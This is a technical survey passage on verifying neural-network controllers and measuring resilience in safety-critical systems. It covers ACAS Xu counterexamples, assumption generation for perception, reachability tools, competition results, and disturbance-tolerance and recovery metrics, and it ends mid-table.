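In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the closed-loop system under favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. If the system is unsafe under these assumptions, adding sensor noise and pilot delay is unlikely to make it safe. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally when no time is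 left until they lose vertical separation.

Their method works backwards from the collision. They first added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the networks on each one instead of analyzing the weights. They then divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, they computed exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under a given advisory, and kept only those in which the networks would have issued that advisory. They repeated this until no states were left or they reached a valid starting state. If no cell can be traced back to a valid starting state, the system with rounding is safe.

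The search usually found a path from a valid start to a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but couldn't get clear in time. In another, a tail chase, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened otherwise. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −π to π. These two angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

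If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounding provably never collides. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It doesn't extend to the original networks, which may behave differently between grid points. The proof fails for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks do lead to a collision in this range, in a fourth case at 964 feet per second.

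Random simulation could have misled a tester into concluding that only slow aircraft were at risk. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, and the fastest aircraft to collide flew at 343 feet per second.

The study is several years old and used networks from an early prototype, so it is not evidence about any system in service today. It is still a clear example of a controller that researchers had studied intensively for years, mostly against requirements that did not cover the collisions it was meant to prevent.

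### Why perception resists specification

The requirement "if a pedestrian is ahead, the network reports one" resembles the ACAS Xu requirement about an intruder ahead, but to prove it, an engineer would have to define *X*, the set of all images that show a pedestrian, as a condition on pixel values. Nobody can write that condition, just as nobody can write one for images of a lane. A man in a dark raincoat at dusk and a child in sunlight may have hardly any pixel values in common, while a poster of a pedestrian may closely match a real one. If such a condition existed, engineers could use it to detect pedestrians and would not need the network.

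Tools can instead check local robustness. The engineer takes one labelled image, lets every pixel vary by up to a small amount ε, and uses the tool to prove that the network's answer stays the same. This *X* is precise, and the proof is useful against slight noise. But the proof covers only images within ε of ones already labelled, and the image of the man in the raincoat is not within ε of the image of the child in sunlight. A network can also be robust around an image in which it has missed the pedestrian.

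Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, add that nobody knows how to use partial guarantees of this kind to show that the whole system is safe. They instead use the parts of the system that engineers can model to derive the requirements that perception must meet.

### Deriving the assumption: an aircraft on a taxiway

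The method divides the system in two. $M_1$ is the controller together with the physical process, and $M_2$ is the camera together with the perception network. With *P* as the safety requirement on the whole system, the argument follows this rule:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

If $M_1$ meets *P* whenever perception satisfies *A*, and perception always satisfies *A*, then the combined system always meets *P*. Many assumptions make the first premise true, including the useless one that every estimate is perfect. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute the weakest assumption, which rules out only behaviour that could break *P*. A perception component keeps the system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

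Their case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. It takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees. In the coarsest model, the position is left, centre or right, with boundaries at 2.7 m on either side, and the heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The computation then runs as follows:

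1. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the controller and no perception network can repair it.
2. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and mark every state in which the aircraft has broken a limit as an error.
3. Work backwards and also mark the states from which no later estimate can prevent the error.
4. Remove the marked states. The sequences of estimates that remain possible form the assumption.

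Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading right. In the model, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right breaks the heading limit, so only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The network's estimate must therefore be one of these three when the aircraft is in this state. Two of them are wrong, but they still lead to the safe turn. The requirement doesn't refer to pixels, and developers can test it on any image for which they know the aircraft's true position and heading.

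The assumptions also have far fewer states than the system models. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a version that refers only to the estimates, so that a monitor could check it during operation without knowing the true position. In the coarsest model, which has three positions, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states and this assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the controller and aircraft have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

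Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove the second premise, that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption, because nobody can model the camera, the light and the weather precisely enough. They measured the network's errors on 11,108 images instead. A rough calculation from their published figures shows that when the aircraft in the example is on the right and heading right, the estimate is one of the three permitted ones only about 74% of the time. This calculation assumes, as their model does, that errors in position and heading are independent. As runs get longer, the probability of violating the estimates-only assumption approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network, so the proof covers a smaller share of runs. A violation doesn't always mean danger, because this version of the assumption has to guarantee safety without reference to the true position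 and is therefore stricter than necessary.

### Computing reachable sets

A model with nine combinations of position and heading is small enough to search completely. Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so for most closed loops a tool has to follow whole sets of states at once. This is called reachability analysis, and it proceeds one control period at a time:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
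2. Bound the commands that the network could issue for any state in the set.
3. Push the set through the equations of motion for one control period, allowing every command within the bound and every permitted disturbance.
4. Check whether the resulting set overlaps the unsafe set at any moment in the period.
5. Repeat from the new set until the time horizon.

Bounding a network's output is hard because its neurons are nonlinear. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a neuron's input is certain to stay on one side of zero, the neuron is linear over that range and easy to handle. If the input could be on either side, the tool can split the problem into two cases, but the number of cases may double with every such neuron. Verifying a network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks. The tool can instead enclose the neuron's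 behaviour between two straight lines, which is quick but includes outputs that the neuron never produces.

The computed sets are therefore usually over-approximations, which contain every state the system can reach and some it can't. If such a set never overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the system never reaches.

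A simplified lane-keeping vehicle shows how the error grows. Once a second, its learned controller shifts it sideways by *u*, and the wind adds a shift *w* of up to 0.1 m in either direction:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k + u_k + w_k$$

The learned controller commands half the estimated offset in the opposite direction, $u = -0.5\,\hat{e}$. If the estimate is accurate to 0.15 m, the command lies within 0.075 m of $-0.5e$, where $e$ is the true offset. The vehicle starts within 0.4 m of the lane centre and must stay within 1 m of it.

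A crude tool bounds the command without tracking which offset produced it. For offsets up to 0.4 m, the command is at most 0.275 m in either direction, so adding the worst cases gives 0.4 + 0.275 + 0.1 = 0.775 m after one second. This sum combines an offset of 0.4 m to the right with a command to go further right, which the controller never issues there. The wider range of offsets then allows larger commands, which widen the next range further. After two seconds the bound is about 1.34 m, which is outside the limit, so the tool cannot prove the requirement.

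A better tool tracks how the command depends on the offset. The new offset is then half the old one plus at most 0.175 m, so it is at most 0.375 m. This is below the initial 0.4 m, so the same step applies again, and the vehicle stays within 0.4 m for as long as the assumption holds. Networks and equations of motion are seldom this simple, so practical tools can't track such relationships perfectly and lose a little precision in every period.

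One remedy is to divide the starting set into small pieces and analyse each separately, because the enclosures are tighter on a small set. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of twelve variables gives 4,096 pieces.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools for physical systems, with a category for closed loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on twelve benchmark systems. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. The table shows some of the results.

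| System | State variables | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
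| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | CORA proved it in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s; JuliaReach failed |
| The same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it; JuliaReach succeeded for half the range of starting velocities |

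The number of variables doesn't explain which systems were hard. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 s, so 10 s contains 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the cruise controller. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequent interaction makes the analysis more conservative. They attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on distance. The requirement can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set had already grown out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable.

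For the robot, training the controller on sets of states, so that it responds similarly to nearby states, reduced CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach solved several of them much faster. Developers who want a proof may therefore do better to plan for it during training than to wait for faster tools.

A small difference in assumptions can reverse a verification result. Three of the tools proved that a controller that updates its command every 0.05 s brings a pendulum into its safe range on time. immrax, which can only analyse controllers that update continuously, found that the same controller fails under that assumption.

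VNN-COMP, the competition for networks in isolation, deals with much larger networks. In 2026 it had 3,618 problems about 553 networks, the largest of them an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A problem's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved it, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Because a proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it, a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

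Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds every number it computes. A requirement that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may therefore fail on the vehicle's processor, so *A* should also include this rounding. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one computer's hardware but not on another's.

### When the assumption is false

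In the simplified lane-keeping example, the vehicle settles within δ + 0.2 m of the lane centre, where δ is the largest estimation error that *A* allows. For δ = 0.15 m, this bound is 0.35 m. If the camera freezes on an image that shows the vehicle at the centre while wind keeps pushing it to one side by 0.1 m every second, *A* is false after two seconds, and after ten the vehicle reaches the 1 m limit and keeps drifting. As with the robot arm whose encoder froze, the proof remains valid but doesn't cover what happens once *A* is false. The same proof would hold for a vehicle that braked safely as soon as its camera froze, so it doesn't distinguish between the two vehicles.

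One could object that the engineer chose *A* too narrowly, since the same controller keeps the vehicle within 1 m for any δ up to 0.8 m. Widening *A* to that limit would cover the first eight seconds of the freeze and the earlier roadworks example, in which the network underestimated the offset by 0.8 m.

The wider assumption makes the guarantee more conservative, expanding the guaranteed band from 0.35 m to 1 m even though the vehicle will almost always stay much closer to the centre. On a road with only 0.6 m to spare, an engineer who relied on this assumption would have to keep the vehicle off the road or make it drive differently, because of errors that may occur once a year. Under the narrower assumption, the vehicle could use the road, but it would have no safety guarantee when those errors occurred.

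Widening an assumption sometimes removes the guarantee entirely. VerticalCAS, one of the ARCH-COMP systems and a relative of ACAS Xu, tells pilots to climb or descend, and pilots may follow its advisories with a range of accelerations. An aircraft that starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second avoids the intruder if its pilots always choose the middle of the range, but Sasaki and colleagues report a violation from the same start if they always choose the acceleration that brings them closer to the intruder. This violation is real, so a better tool could not restore the guarantee.

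Some authors measure a system's resilience by how far *A* can be widened before *G* fails. For a given controller and requirement, the weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues marks the limit. To widen *A* further, an engineer has to change the controller or accept a weaker *G*. In the lane-keeping example, no value of δ covers a camera that stays frozen, because the error keeps growing for as long as the wind pushes the vehicle sideways.

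## Resilience as the largest disturbance tolerated

The simplified lane-keeping vehicle tolerates estimation errors of up to 0.8 m. If we measure resilience by such a limit, a system is more resilient when it takes a larger disturbance to make it violate its requirement.

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, state the idea formally for a system that moves in steps:

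$$x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k)$$

The function *f* describes how the system moves when nothing disturbs it, and *d* is the disturbance. Nothing is known about *d* except its size. At every step, each of its components lies between −ε and ε, where ε is the radius of the disturbance. The requirement ψ is a temporal-logic formula over a finite number of steps, with operators like those of signal temporal logic. Let ξ(x, ε) be the set of all runs that start in state *x* under disturbances of radius ε. The resilience of *x* for ψ is then

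$$g_\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every run in } \xi(x,\varepsilon) \text{ satisfies } \psi\} & \text{if the undisturbed run satisfies } \psi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The supremum, "sup", is the upper end of the range of tolerated radii, whether or not the system tolerates that end point. The resilience of a set of starting states is that of its least resilient member. A value of 0 can mean either that the undisturbed run already fails or that it passes so narrowly that the slightest disturbance could violate the requirement.

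### A value worked out by hand

Suppose the next state is 0.5 times the present state plus a disturbance of size at most ε. The system starts at 0 and must stay between −1 and 1 forever. The worst disturbance has size ε and the same sign at every step, which takes the state to ε, 1.5ε, 1.75ε, and so on toward 2ε. The system therefore meets the requirement as long as 2ε ≤ 1, so its resilience is 0.5. If it only had to stay within the limits for three steps, the condition would be 1.75ε ≤ 1 and its resilience would be about 0.57.

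The lane-keeping model follows the same equation, with the wind plus half the estimation error as the disturbance. The vehicle can tolerate a disturbance of up to 0.5 m, and the wind accounts for 0.1 m of that. This leaves 0.4 m for half the estimation error, so the limit on the full error is 0.8 m.

### "And" and "or"

A smaller radius allows fewer disturbances, so a system that tolerates one radius also tolerates every smaller one. The tolerated radii for a requirement therefore form an interval that starts at 0. A radius is tolerated for "ψ₁ and ψ₂" only if it lies in both intervals, so the value of the conjunction is the smaller of the two values. For "ψ₁ or ψ₂", lying in either interval is enough, so the value is at least the larger of the two.

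The resilience of a disjunction can be much larger than that of either half, because some runs may satisfy one half while the remaining runs satisfy the other. Suppose the next state is *w*, where *w* is the disturbance. "The next state is at least 0" and "the next state is at most 0" each have resilience 0, since any positive radius allows both negative and positive *w*. But every number is either at least 0 or at most 0, so no disturbance can violate the disjunction and its resilience is infinite. In a milder example from Saoud and colleagues, the undisturbed state lands exactly on the border between two adjoining boxes. The resilience is 0 for each box alone and 0.5 for their union.

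Because of this asymmetry, the value of "always" can be computed exactly from the values for the individual steps. It is the smallest of them, because "always" behaves like "and". "Eventually" behaves like "or", so the same values give only a lower bound.

### Exact values and sampled ones

In a linear system, disturbances add up with fixed weights. In the worked example, the latest push counts in full, the one before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. The weights add up to 2 and the distance to the limit is 1, so the largest disturbance tolerated is 1/2, or 0.5. Saoud and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the exact value for linear systems with many variables, provided the requirement is that the state stays in a region with flat sides or is in such a region at a given step. If the starting states form a convex region with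 corners, checking the corners is enough. In one example, the four corners of a square have values of 0.417, 0.138, 0.120 and 0.117, and the smallest of these, 0.117, is the value for the whole square.

Saoud and colleagues applied the method to a model of nine rooms in a ring that lose heat to the outside air, which is at 0 °C. The rooms start at 24 to 25 °C and must be at 21 to 22 °C on the third step. The paper reports that the outside temperature may vary by 2.23 °C in either direction. However, with its published parameters, rooms that start at 24 °C cool to about 20.9 °C even without a disturbance. This misses the target, so by the paper's own definition the tolerance should be 0. A second scenario, in which the rooms start at 50 to 51 °C, doesn't have this problem, and its reported tolerance is 3.12 °C.

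For "eventually" requirements, scenario optimisation draws disturbances at random and looks for the largest radius at which all the drawn runs succeed. In a test on an electric motor whose current and speed must reach a target range within three steps, this method gave a radius of 0.0485, with a stated confidence of 99%. However, some of 1,000 random runs simulated within this radius missed the target. The true value must therefore be lower, because the definition requires every run to succeed.

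The largest tolerated disturbance is even harder to compute for nonlinear systems. For a car following another at a set distance, Saoud and colleagues first enclosed the nonlinear equations between linear ones and obtained a radius of 0.0042. A solver that handles the nonlinear equations directly gave 0.0121, almost three times as much, so a low radius may be due to the method rather than the car. The same radius also applies to different physical quantities. At 0.0121, the speed of the car in front can vary by about 0.012 m/s and the resistance on the following car by 16.6 N.

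### Choosing the controller

The 2024 definition applies to a given controller. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search for the controller that maximises resilience. For a linear system with a linear controller, they convert this search into an equivalent optimisation problem that does not involve individual disturbances. This problem is polynomial and may have several local optima, so their solver, which guarantees only a local optimum, may not find the most resilient controller.

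The approach was tested on a mobile robot that must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6. The resulting controller tolerates disturbances within a radius of 0.0686. The robot met the requirement in all 100 runs with disturbances drawn from within this radius, but missed the first region in a run with a larger disturbance.

For nonlinear systems they use scenario optimisation, which can also respect limits on the controller's commands. The table shows their results for a car that has to reach one combination of distance and speed at step 3 and another at step 4. The values in the last column hold with 99% confidence.

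| Disturbance sequences drawn | Radius found | Chance that a new sequence breaks the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | at most 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | at most 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | at most 4.6% |

A controller with quadratic terms tolerated larger disturbances than the linear one. With 100 sequences, Ait Si and colleagues give its radius as 0.078 in the text and 0.045 in a caption, both above the linear controller's 0.0367.

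The percentages apply only to new sequences drawn in the same random way. In the worked example, a radius of 0.6 is too large even for three steps, since a steady push takes the state to 1.05. But if each disturbance is drawn uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6, only about one run in 5,000 leaves the limits, because all three pushes must be close to full strength in the same direction. A test with 500 random runs would probably miss the violation, but a steady full-strength crosswind or an attacker would cause it within three steps.

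### Control effort and energy

A controller can resist disturbances only as far as its actuators allow. If steering can shift a vehicle by at most 0.2 m per second, a steady wind that shifts it by 0.3 m per second will eventually push it out of its lane, whatever the controller does. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore compute the largest disturbance the system can tolerate for a given limit on the commands. They also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest limit on the commands that still allows the system to meet the requirement under a given disturbance, which they call the effort metric. A designer can also weight the two metrics and optimise the combination.

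For linear systems, including those whose equations change over time, the reformulations are exact. They are easiest to solve for an open-loop controller, which fixes all its commands in advance, because the problem then becomes a linear program. But such a controller can't react to disturbances as they occur. If a vehicle's offset is the sum of all disturbances so far and must stay within 1 m, a plan fixed in advance tolerates only 0.1 m per step over ten steps. For nonlinear systems, the guarantees are again probabilistic. The case studies include those from the 2025 paper and two new ones.

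Energy is a separate cost, because a controller may stay within its limits and still drain the battery. Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure energy as the sum of the squared commands. Their metric is the energy needed under the worst disturbance minus the energy needed without one:

$$r(x_0;\psi) = E_{\text{mal}}(x_0;\psi) - E_{\text{nom}}(x_0;\psi)$$

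This measure is a cost, so lower is better, unlike with a radius, and the rules for combining requirements change accordingly. If one task follows another, their costs add up. If the system may choose between two tasks, the cost is at most the larger of the two. The method computes costs with quadratic programs, which can be solved efficiently. Das and colleagues describe the computation as exact for staying in a region, reaching it at a set time or reaching it by a deadline, but they warn that exact results for combined tasks are generally difficult to obtain. They tested the method on models of a fighter jet and a mobile robot.

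### Continuous time and connected systems

A discrete-time model leaves out what happens between steps. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to continuous time and to requirements in signal temporal logic. They first compute an envelope around the undisturbed run that contains every disturbed one. For example, if dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ ε, the disturbed and undisturbed states differ by at most ε(1 − e^(−t)) at time *t*. This is always less than ε, so a system that starts at 0 and must stay within 1 of 0 tolerates a disturbance radius of 1.

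Scenario optimisation then finds the largest radius for which the envelope meets the requirement. With several variables, the envelope usually includes states that the system can't reach, so this radius is a lower bound on the system's resilience. The case studies are a motor, the temperature of a building, a nonlinear numerical example and a vehicle avoiding a collision.

The same radius can serve as a contract between connected systems. In a power network, each unit disturbs its neighbours, and how much depends on how well it keeps to its own limits. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, treat a neighbour's influence as a disturbance. For two systems, their algorithm works as follows:

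1. Compute the largest disturbance that the first system tolerates.
2. Tighten the second system's requirement so that its influence on the first stays below that.
3. Compute what the second system tolerates under the tighter requirement, and tighten the first system's requirement in the same way.
4. Repeat until neither requirement changes.

Suppose both systems follow the worked example, so each tolerates a disturbance of up to 0.5 if its state must stay within 1, and each disturbs the other by 0.4 times its own state. The disturbance is then at most 0.4, which is below 0.5, so both requirements can stay as they are. If each system instead disturbs the other by its full state, the second must stay within 0.5, where it tolerates only 0.25, so the first must stay within 0.25, and so on. The algorithm never finishes because the limits keep shrinking.

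Monir and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm stops, the contracts are correct and no larger assumption of the same shape would work. The proof relies on the computed radii, so any error in a sampled radius carries over into the contract. They tested the method on linear examples and on a nonlinear model of a small direct-current power grid.

### Learned controllers as black boxes

All these methods need equations for the closed loop, which are hard to use if the controller is a large neural network. Reinforcement learning trains such a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, rewarding good results. The real machine always differs somewhat from the simulator, for example in friction or mass. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2024) examines how large these differences can become before the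 controller breaks its requirement.

They describe each difference by a list δ of system parameters, such as the mass of a cart, the strength of the wind or the sharpness of a car's response to steering. The values used in training are δ₀. A controller tolerates δ if every run with those parameters satisfies a requirement in signal temporal logic. Its tolerance is the largest set of parameter values that it tolerates. This set can have any shape and may even consist of separate pieces. Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to compute for a black-box controller in a system with random behaviour, so they look for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement:

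$$\min_\delta \|\delta - \delta_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Gamma(\delta) < 0$$

Here Γ(δ) is the lowest score of any run with parameters δ. The analysis focuses on small deviations because these are more likely to occur in practice, so engineers should first fix the violations they cause. Any violation also gives an upper bound on the radius, which complements the lower bounds for nonlinear systems. If a deviation at distance 0.1 breaks the requirement, the controller can't tolerate all deviations up to 0.2.

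The search aims for a deviation that is close to δ₀ and has a low score, but deviations close to δ₀ tend to have high scores. An ordinary search tool can combine the distance and the score into one number, but it tends to miss small deviations that only just break the requirement. Zhang and colleagues separate the two aims into two layers. The upper layer proposes deviations, and for each one the lower layer simulates up to 100 runs to look for the lowest score. The upper layer uses that result to choose the next deviations, up to a total of 100.

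One heuristic for guiding the search is based on the tendency of learned controllers to fit their training simulator too closely. It compares the worst run under a deviation with the worst run under δ₀. In one example, two deviations for a simulated car were about equally far from δ₀ and had nearly equal scores, 0.130 and 0.125. The worst run under the first had a similarity of 0.900 to the worst run under δ₀, compared with 0.995 for the second, so the search should continue toward the first.

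The comparison covers six simulated systems, with three runs of each method and up to 10,000 simulations per run. The table shows the distance to the closest violation found. The distances are scaled, so they are best used to compare methods on the same system.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
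| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a straight track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a closer violation than the one-layer search in every case where both could run. The heuristic improved the result on four systems and worsened it on two. With only three runs each, small differences, such as that between 0.299 and 0.296, may be due to chance.

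The lunar lander shows that failing to find a violation does not prove the controller tolerates every deviation in the tested range. The one-layer search found no violations in up to 30,000 simulations, but the two-layer search found some very close to the training conditions. The true limit may also be lower than 0.020, since a better search might find a closer violation. Zhang and colleagues therefore label deviations without a known violation as "not falsified in the given budget". A single run is enough to prove that a violation exists, at least in the simulator.

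### What happens beyond the radius

The value measures how large a disturbance a system tolerates before it violates its requirement, so two systems with the same value may behave completely differently after a violation. Suppose two vehicles both follow the worked example while they are within 1 m of the lane centre. Beyond 1 m, the first continues to steer back, while the second switches its controller off and drifts into the ditch. Both have a value of 0.5, because a run fails as soon as the vehicle leaves the band.

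Including recovery in the requirement, for example "whenever the offset exceeds 1 m, it returns within 3 s", doesn't fix this, although the definition allows such a formula. The disturbance never has to stop, so at any radius above 0.5 a steady push can hold even the first vehicle beyond 1 m indefinitely, and both values remain 0.5.

The same feature makes the value understate tolerance to brief shocks. Starting from the lane centre, the vehicle can tolerate a single push of 1 m, twice its radius, if nothing else disturbs it. For rare but severe events, counting disturbances may be more useful than limiting their size.

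### Robustness under another name?

If robust means continuing to meet a requirement despite disturbances of a stated size, then the value Saoud and colleagues define measures robustness. It is the largest disturbance size for which the system still meets the requirement.

They avoid the word "robustness" because it already means the score of a run in temporal logic, which is a different quantity. The system in the worked example keeps 0.5 of its state at each step. If a second system keeps 0.9, both stay at 0 forever without disturbance, so "always within 1" has a score of 1 for both. But disturbances fade much more slowly in the second system and can add up to 10ε, so its value is only 0.1. The score is the distance between a run and the limit, while the value also depends on how the system amplifies or damps disturbances.

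This justifies a new word, but not necessarily "resilience". Das and colleagues take what they call a "disturbance-tolerance view" of resilience and contrast it with fault tolerance, which involves detecting and recovering from failures. In their 2026 paper on control effort, Ait Si and colleagues even write that resilience captures "a system's intrinsic robustness". Other authors, including Chen and colleagues, use "resilience" for recovery after a violation, so a buyer who reads that a controller has a resilience of 0.5 could easily expect it to recover. "Tolerance", the term Zhang and colleagues use, doesn't create that expectation.

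## Resilience as timely and lasting recovery

Chen and colleagues define resilience by what happens after a system violates its requirement. They measure how soon the system meets the requirement again (recoverability) and how long it then keeps meeting it (durability). Their definition therefore distinguishes between two vehicles that tolerate the same largest disturbance when one steers back after leaving its lane and the other drifts into the ditch.

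### The recovery formula

Let φ be any requirement in signal temporal logic, α the deadline for recovery, and β the time for which the recovery must last. One formula combines them:

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \;\equiv\; \neg\varphi \;\, U_{[0,\alpha]} \;\, G_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi$$

Suppose the system is violating φ when we evaluate the formula. The formula is true if φ stays false until some moment at most α later and then holds for at least β. The interval [0,β) excludes its end point, so φ may fail again exactly β after the recovery. For the lane-keeping vehicle, let φ be |e| ≤ 1, with α = 2 s and β = 10 s. The vehicle must then return to within 1 m of the lane centre in at most 2 s and stay there for the next 10 s.

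Three older patterns come close to this formula, and Chen and colleagues explain why none of them is enough.

| Pattern | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G φ | Forbids every violation, however brief |
| Progress | G(¬φ → F φ), with time bounds | Allows a vehicle to weave in and out of its lane forever, as long as each return is on time |
| Stabilisation | F[0,α] G[0,β) φ | Requires a lasting return by the deadline, but allows failed returns before it |
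| Recovery | ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ | Requires the first return to be both on time and lasting |

Of the three, stabilisation is the closest to the recovery formula. Suppose a vehicle is outside its lane at time 0, returns at 0.5 s, leaves again at 1.0 s, and returns for good at 1.5 s. This run satisfies the stabilisation formula because the return at 1.5 s is within the 2 s deadline and lasts. It fails the recovery formula because the first return lasted only half a second. Chen and colleagues count only the first return because they want to time it, and it would be unclear which return to time if several could satisfy the formula.

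This choice makes the formula sensitive to noise. As a vehicle crosses the 1 m line, its measured offset may flicker between 0.99 m and 1.01 m, and the first reading below 1 m would count as a failed recovery. A designer can avoid this by building a short window into φ, such as "within 1 m for the next half second", so that a single good reading no longer counts as a return.

### Two scores instead of one

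The usual robustness score of a formula is a distance, such as 15 cm to spare. Chen and colleagues instead score the recovery formula with two times. Let $t_{rec}$ be the time until φ first holds, which is 0 if it holds already. Let $t_{dur}$ be how long φ then holds, up to the next violation or the end of the recording. The score is the pair

$$(\alpha - t_{rec},\;\; t_{dur} - \beta)$$

The first number is how long before the deadline the system recovers, and the second is how much longer than required it stays recovered. A negative number means the system missed the corresponding bound.

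Some pairs have no natural order. A system that scores (2, 5) recovers 2 s early and stays compliant for 5 s longer than it must. One that scores (3, 3) recovers 1 s sooner but stays compliant for 2 s less. Which is better depends on the application. A driver in heavy traffic may want the faster return, while a chemical plant may benefit more from the longer quiet period. Chen and colleagues keep both pairs.

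The pair (1, 1) is better than (−2, 3) in the first number and worse in the second. But the system that scores (1, 1) met both bounds, while the one that scores (−2, 3) recovered two seconds too late. Chen and colleagues therefore compare signs before sizes. They count a positive number as 1, zero as 0 and a negative number as −1, and rank the pair with the larger sum higher. So (1, 1), with a sum of 2, ranks above (−2, 3), with a sum of 0. If the sums are equal, one pair ranks higher only if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one.

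The rule gives some odd results when a system misses one bound. With β = 10 s, suppose one vehicle returns to its lane a tenth of a second late and then stays there for more than ten minutes, scoring (−0.1, 600). Another returns a second early but leaves again after a tenth of a second, scoring (1, −9.9). The signs sum to 0 in both cases, so the rule doesn't rank the vehicles, though most passengers would clearly prefer the first. A system that recovers exactly at the deadline satisfies the formula, but (0, 600) ranks below (1, 1) because zero doesn't count as positive.

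Recovery formulas can be combined with "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". "And" and "always" keep the worst pairs, while "or" and "eventually" keep the best. Some pairs can't be ranked against each other, so several may remain, and the score of a combined formula is therefore a set of pairs.

### Three outcomes for the frozen camera

In the lane-keeping example, the camera freezes at time 0, and the vehicle drifts out and later returns at 0.5 m/s. The outcome depends on when the handover to the fallback controller finishes. The table assumes the vehicle checks its offset every 0.1 s, α is 2 s, β is 10 s, and the recording ends 20 s after the vehicle returns to the 1 m band.

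| Handover complete | Peak offset | Violates \|e\| ≤ 1 | Pair from the first violation | Hard limit of 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.5 m | Never | None | Met |
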